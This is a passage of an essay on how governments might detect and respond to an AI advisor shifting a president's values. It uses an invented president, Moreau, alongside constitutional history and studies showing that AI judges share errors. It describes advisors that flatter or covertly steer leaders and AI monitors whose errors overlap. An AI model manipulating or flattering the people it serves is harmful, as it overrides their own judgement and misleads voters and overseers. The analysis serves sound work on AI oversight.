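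Both errors would be serious for a president such as Moreau. Officials who override a real change of mind substitute their judgement for an elected leader's, and any minister who dislikes her new policy could claim that it came from a chatbot. If they honour an induced change, the country gets a policy that voters didn't choose and that Moreau might not have chosen without the advisor. The balance also depends on whether a later government could reverse the decision, as it could by renegotiating a contract but not after an old forest has been logged.

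When a court sets aside a will, it usually falls back on an earlier will or the ordinary rules of inheritance. Moreau's office might similarly cancel a lease and return to the previous plan, but she would still prefer mining.

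## Who should act on a warning?

Anyone considering cancelling President Moreau's mining lease should first ask how often a warning of drift would be right. Who should then act is mostly a constitutional question. The evidence on that question comes from the US Constitution, legal commentary and disputes over real presidents, none of which involved an AI advisor. The figures for Moreau and other advised leaders are invented.

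### How often a warning would be right

Suppose 5% of advised leaders have drifted, and a test flags 80% of them and 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 leaders, it would flag 40 of the 50 who have drifted and 95 of the 950 who haven't. Only 40 of the 135 warnings, or about 30%, would be correct.

The share of warnings that are correct depends heavily on how common drift is, which nobody knows. It would be two-thirds if one leader in five had drifted, but about 7% if one in 100 had. Even a correct warning means only that the leader's values have changed. If half of the drifted leaders had changed for the better, only about 15% of the 135 warnings would point to a harmful change.

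A second, equally accurate test would remove most of the false warnings if its errors were independent of the first test's. It would confirm 32 of the 40 correct warnings but only nine or ten of the 95 false ones, so about 77% of the leaders whom both tests flag would have drifted. However, requiring both tests to agree would miss 18 of the 50 drifted leaders, compared with ten for one test alone. Even 77% is too low to justify overriding a leader if overriding one who hasn't drifted would do much more harm than deferring to one who has.

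The real methods are not independent. A recession could change Moreau's answers to the sealed questionnaire, her unadvised decisions and the questions she types into the log, even if the advisor had no influence on her. A simulation of her learns from her recorded answers, so it reproduces their quirks. If the second test repeated half of the first one's false alarms and still confirmed 32 real cases, only 40% of the warnings given by both tests would be correct.

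If AI systems do the checking, their mistakes can also overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models' mistakes were more alike when the models were accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors grow more similar as models become more capable. An office that uses the two best models on the market may therefore get the same mistake from both.

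Having several AI systems vote doesn't solve this, because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares AI systems using other AI systems as judges. In up to 28% of its comparisons, counting each judge's vote as a separate observation produced a significant difference that disappeared once the analysis allowed for shared errors. These studies used quizzes and ratings, and a president's conversation log may be harder or easier to judge. But if three AI systems read Moreau's log and all report a slant, her office should not count that as three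 independent pieces of evidence.

The office could run the same methods on former ministers who don't use an advisor. Every warning about them would be a false alarm about AI influence, so the office could see how often two methods give a false alarm about the same person. The leader's friend Ines, the auditor and whoever scores the questionnaire should also write down their conclusions before they hear each other's. If Ines learns that the questionnaire led to a warning, she will start remembering odd remarks.

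### Who could receive it

Most single warnings may be wrong, so the first response should take little effort and be easy to undo. The possible recipients of a warning differ in what they can see and in how much damage they could do by believing a false one.

| Recipient | What they could check | What they could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | Her old answers and reasons | Seek a second opinion, pause the advisor, reconsider a decision | She may approve of the change |
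| A confidant | Her conduct in private | Raise it with her, ask for a retest | No power beyond persuasion |
| An auditor | The log, replays of her questions, the baseline | Report, or order a pause if the rules allow it | Depends on whoever appoints the auditor |
| A legislature | Contracts, testimony, records it can compel | Hold hearings, cut the advisor's funding, remove her on legal grounds | Her opponents gain from a finding of drift |
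| A court | Evidence that both sides have contested | Order disclosure, cancel an unlawful contract, remove her in some countries | Can act only if someone has broken the law |
| The public | Published evidence and her record | Protest, or vote her out | Can't see secret papers and may wait years for an election |

Moreau should usually hear the warning first. She could ask foresters and economists who haven't read the advisor's briefings to review the lease, and stop using the advisor for three months while she waits. A US president could go further and temporarily hand power to the vice president under section 3 of the 25th Amendment. *Presidential Inability and Subjective Meaning* argues that the president alone decides what counts as inability under that section. Presidents have used it for medical procedures under general anaesthetic, and that reading would also let one use it to spend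 a month without an AI advisor.

But telling people that an AI system has steered them often changes little. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants who had picked a book chose whether to keep it or take a cash bonus, then chose again after a debriefing. The share keeping the book fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on how the experiment had presented the books, and the smallest fall could have been chance. Perhaps the participants liked their books. Moreau may also like her lease, so a warning addressed only to her would have the least effect if she endorses the change.

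Giving an auditor power over the advisor, but not the leader, is a reasonable next step. The auditor could order a pause, a change of instructions or a switch to another developer's system, and Moreau would still be free to lease the forest. A pause over a false warning would leave her without the advisor for a while. If the warning was true, the pause would stop further influence but might not restore her earlier priorities.

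Legislators can compel evidence that an auditor may not get, such as the developer's contracts. This is one reason the Democrats' demand for Donald Trump's chatbot records matters. But legislators are also the leader's rivals, so a finding of drift is useful to them whether or not it is correct.

### What the 25th Amendment requires

Section 4 of the same amendment is the best-known procedure for taking power from a leader who may not agree to give it up. John Feerick, a law professor who helped to frame the amendment, sets out the text and its history in the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession Amendment—Section 4*. The procedure has several steps:

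1. The vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments, at present eight of 15, declare in writing to the leaders of both houses of Congress that the president is "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office".
2. The vice president immediately becomes acting president. The president keeps the title but loses the powers.
3. The president can reply in writing that no inability exists, and gets the powers back unless the vice president and the department heads repeat their declaration within four days.
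4. If they repeat it, Congress has 21 days to decide. The president returns to power unless two-thirds of both houses vote that the inability continues.

Nobody has ever used section 4 of the 25th Amendment. Congress can't start the process, and the Democrats who won both houses in November 2026 couldn't make the vice president act, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump and the 25th Amendment* (2026) explains.

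The amendment doesn't define "unable". The Congressional Research Service says the drafters apparently left the word ambiguous so that later officials could deal with unforeseen events. The drafters certainly didn't foresee an AI advisor that changes a president's values. But they did say what they had in mind. Feerick quotes Senator Birch Bayh, who spoke of an impairment of the president's faculties. Representative Richard Poff described a president who is unconscious or paralysed, and one whose mental debility leaves him unable or unwilling to make any rational decision, including the decision to stand aside. Feerick says it is clear from the history that poor judgement and unpopularity don't count.

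If Moreau were a US president, her officials could show that she wants something different from what she wanted in January, but the procedure depends on whether she can do the job. She is conscious and rational, reads her papers, explains her reasons and answers hostile questions on television.

Even the broadest readings of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment don't help much. Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026) summarises a guide by a Yale Law School clinic, which concludes that officials may infer a medical inability from a pattern of erratic conduct without a formal diagnosis. "Unable" might also cover a kidnapped president, or one whose conflict of interest prevents him from serving the country in a particular situation. A lawyer could try to compare an advisor under a foreign power's secret instructions to a kidnapper, but that argument wouldn't extend to a flattering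 advisor with no such instructions. The clinic also says that section 4 can't cover disputes over policy, and whether to mine a forest is a policy question.

Even if the wording of Section 4 allowed officials to remove a drifted leader, its procedure would defeat the attempt. Kalt (2019), in *Section Four of the Twenty-fifth Amendment*, argues that the procedure makes it easy to take power from a president who can't object and hard to take it from one who does. He expects officials to use it only if the president can't communicate, is so obviously impaired that the Cabinet is almost unanimous and sure of winning in Congress, is about to do something irreversibly catastrophic, or needs to be sidelined during an impeachment. In the last two cases, he adds, the president must also be at least arguably unable to do the job. Moreau would object, and she would do so articulately. A drifted leader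 who was about to start a nuclear war might fall under Kalt's third case, but officials would then be acting on the danger of the order, and the source of her values would hardly matter.

The people who must begin the process are also poorly placed to judge drift. The drafters chose the Cabinet partly because its members know the president and would inspire public confidence. But Moreau's ministers may have used the same advisor all year, some may owe their posts to her enthusiasm for mining, and she can dismiss them. Woodrow Wilson's wife and doctor hid how ill he was, and when Wilson heard that his secretary of state had been calling Cabinet meetings, he fired him. Senator Robert Kennedy cited that case when he expressed reservations about relying on the Cabinet.

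Congress may pass a law giving the Cabinet's part in the process to another body, though the vice president would still have to agree. In April 2026 Jamie Raskin, one of the two lawmakers who later demanded the chatbot records, introduced a bill, *H.R. 8275* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), for a commission of 17 people. Eight would be doctors, half of them psychiatrists, and eight would be former senior officials, four from each party. Those 16 would choose a chair. If Congress ordered an examination, the commission would have 72 hours to carry it out.

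The commission would ask whether illness, drink, drugs or "any other condition or contingency" had left the president without "sufficient understanding or capacity" for the office. Someone could argue that "any other condition" covers AI influence, but Moreau would still pass because she understands her job. Under the bill, the commission would also take into account any refusal to be examined. If a values test worked the same way, a president who refused on principle to let strangers examine her convictions would look more suspicious than one whose values had drifted and who was glad to explain why.

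### A president and her confidante

South Korea has removed a president for letting a friend interfere in her decisions. In late 2016 the public learned that Choi, a lifelong friend of President Park Geun-hye with no public office, had been intervening in state affairs. According to Yun's *Impeachment of the President as Revolution under the Rule of Law* (2020), Choi substituted her own decisions for the president's and served her own interests. The National Assembly impeached Park by 234 votes out of 300, which suspended her immediately, and the Constitutional Court removed her in March 2017.

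The court asked whether Park had broken the law and whether the breach was grave enough to justify removing her, so it didn't have to decide whether her wishes were authentically hers. It found that she had let a friend, a private citizen, intervene in government, helped her to profit, passed her confidential documents and concealed all this. It rejected other charges, including one about Park's handling of the Sewol ferry disaster. In 2004 the same court had let President Roh Moo-hyun stay in office after weighing the gravity of his breach against the effect of removing him.

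This approach would transfer fairly well to some AI cases. If Moreau secretly gave state papers to a private chatbot whose developer then won contracts from her, a court could examine the papers, the contracts and the concealment. Her sincerity would not matter. But if she openly used an approved advisor and it led her, over a year, to prefer revenue to forests, a court could do nothing. She would have broken no law and concealed nothing, so the court would have no reason to ask who had influenced her.

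### How a finding of drift could be abused

A body that could declare an elected leader's values "not her own" might undo an election whenever she changed a policy. It would be more dangerous than a medical panel because she would have almost no way to answer it. A president said to be unwell can take a memory test in public. But officials could treat Moreau's best arguments for mining as further symptoms of drift, for the same reason that her own approval of the change is weak evidence.

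Regular testing over a leader's four-year term would probably produce at least one false alarm, which her opponents could use against her. She might then face a debate about her mind in the same week as a vote on the budget.

Peru's constitution shows the danger of a vague standard for removing a leader. It allows Congress to remove a president for "permanent moral incapacity". When Congress used the clause against Martín Vizcarra in 2020, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights warned that the lack of an objective definition gave legislators discretion that could erode democratic institutions. Congress used it again in October 2025 to remove Dina Boluarte, whose approval was around 3%, according to International IDEA's *Peru* (2025). The vote was 122 to 0. Lawmakers accused her of corruption and of using excessive force against demonstrators, and her lawyer said she had 50 minutes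 between notification and the hearing, according to JURIST's *Peru Congress removes President Boluarte from office on moral incapacity grounds*. She may well have deserved removal, but Congress could have used the same clause against a president who didn't.

In the United States, a dispute about whether a president's decisions were his own has already become a partisan weapon. In October 2025, the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee reported on Joe Biden's use of the autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature. *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025) claims that aides concealed Biden's decline and exercised his authority, and that the actions they signed by autopen were invalid. The committee relied on 14 interviews and depositions.

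Tapper and Grayer, in *GOP-led Oversight Committee says Biden pardons signed by autopen are ‘void’*, report that the House Oversight Committee raised serious questions about how the White House handled pardons. One set of approvals passed by word of mouth through several aides before an email authorised the signatures. But the committee cited no direct evidence that anyone other than Biden had made the decisions, which he said were all his own, and it never subpoenaed him. A month later Trump announced that he had terminated the autopen-signed actions, and the committee's chairman welcomed the move (*Chairman Comer Applauds President Trump’s Termination of Biden Executive Actions*, 2025). Federal prosecutors later dropped a criminal investigation into the autopen use because they couldn't find a legal basis to continue, according to a source in CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and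 aides closed*.

The committee treated missing paperwork as grounds for voiding a president's decisions. It wanted approvals written at the time that anyone could trace to the president's own consent. Moreau would easily meet that standard, because she signs every lease herself and can say why. A president whose values had never changed would fail it if their staff kept poor records. A complete interaction log would therefore protect an honest leader against this kind of accusation, even if it never detected drift.

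### Safeguards and where they fall short

Consent in advance answers part of the objection. Before the advisor arrives, Moreau could sign a document that names the tests, the people who will run them and the steps they may take, such as an automatic three-month pause after two warnings. She would have chosen the rules, so nobody would be imposing a theory of her true self on her. But she could withdraw her consent, and a document that forbade this would have the same problem as the promise the young Russian asked of his wife. Her consent also can't give an auditor powers that belong to voters or parliament. And a candidate who intends to rely heavily on an AI advisor has little reason to sign.

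Warnings that only inform are the safest, because a body that can't remove anyone is less useful to a conspirator. They are also weak, as the debriefed book-buyers suggest, but even a private warning has some force if officials might leak it.

Publishing the evidence would let voters decide, and it was voters to whom Moreau made her promise about the forest. An auditor could publish the changed answers, the replay results and the known error rates while keeping the conversations secret, but voters would then have to trust the auditor's summary. Newspapers might also report a warning with a 30% chance of being right as though it were a diagnosis. A warning published before an election could do serious harm if it was false, and one published afterwards would come too late for voters to use. A rule that fixes the publication dates years ahead would at least stop officials from choosing when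 to publish.

An office could also slow down irreversible decisions. If two warnings automatically delayed the felling of an old forest for 90 days, parliament could debate it and Moreau could still go ahead. The delay is a real power over an elected leader, so it should cover only a short list of decisions that parliament has agreed on beforehand. It would be useless in a crisis that lasts a week.

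These safeguards all assume that somebody can hold the leader to the rules. A ruler who controls the courts, the legislature and the press can revoke the consent document, dismiss the auditor and ban publication. Wilson's secretary of state lost only his job, but an official in a dictatorship who reported that the ruler's values had changed could lose far more, and the ruler's friends know it. A warning could reach such a ruler only if he wanted it, perhaps because he feared that a foreign power was steering him. That fear would give him good reason to check the advisor for hostile instructions, but much less reason to check it for flattery.

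The advisor's developer might be the only party outside the leader's control that could act. It could check its own instructions to the model, correct a model that agrees too readily, or suspend the service. But that would give a company that doesn't answer to voters a say over a head of state, and the company might have sold him the service. The leader could also switch to an openly published model on his own computers, which the developer can't shut off.
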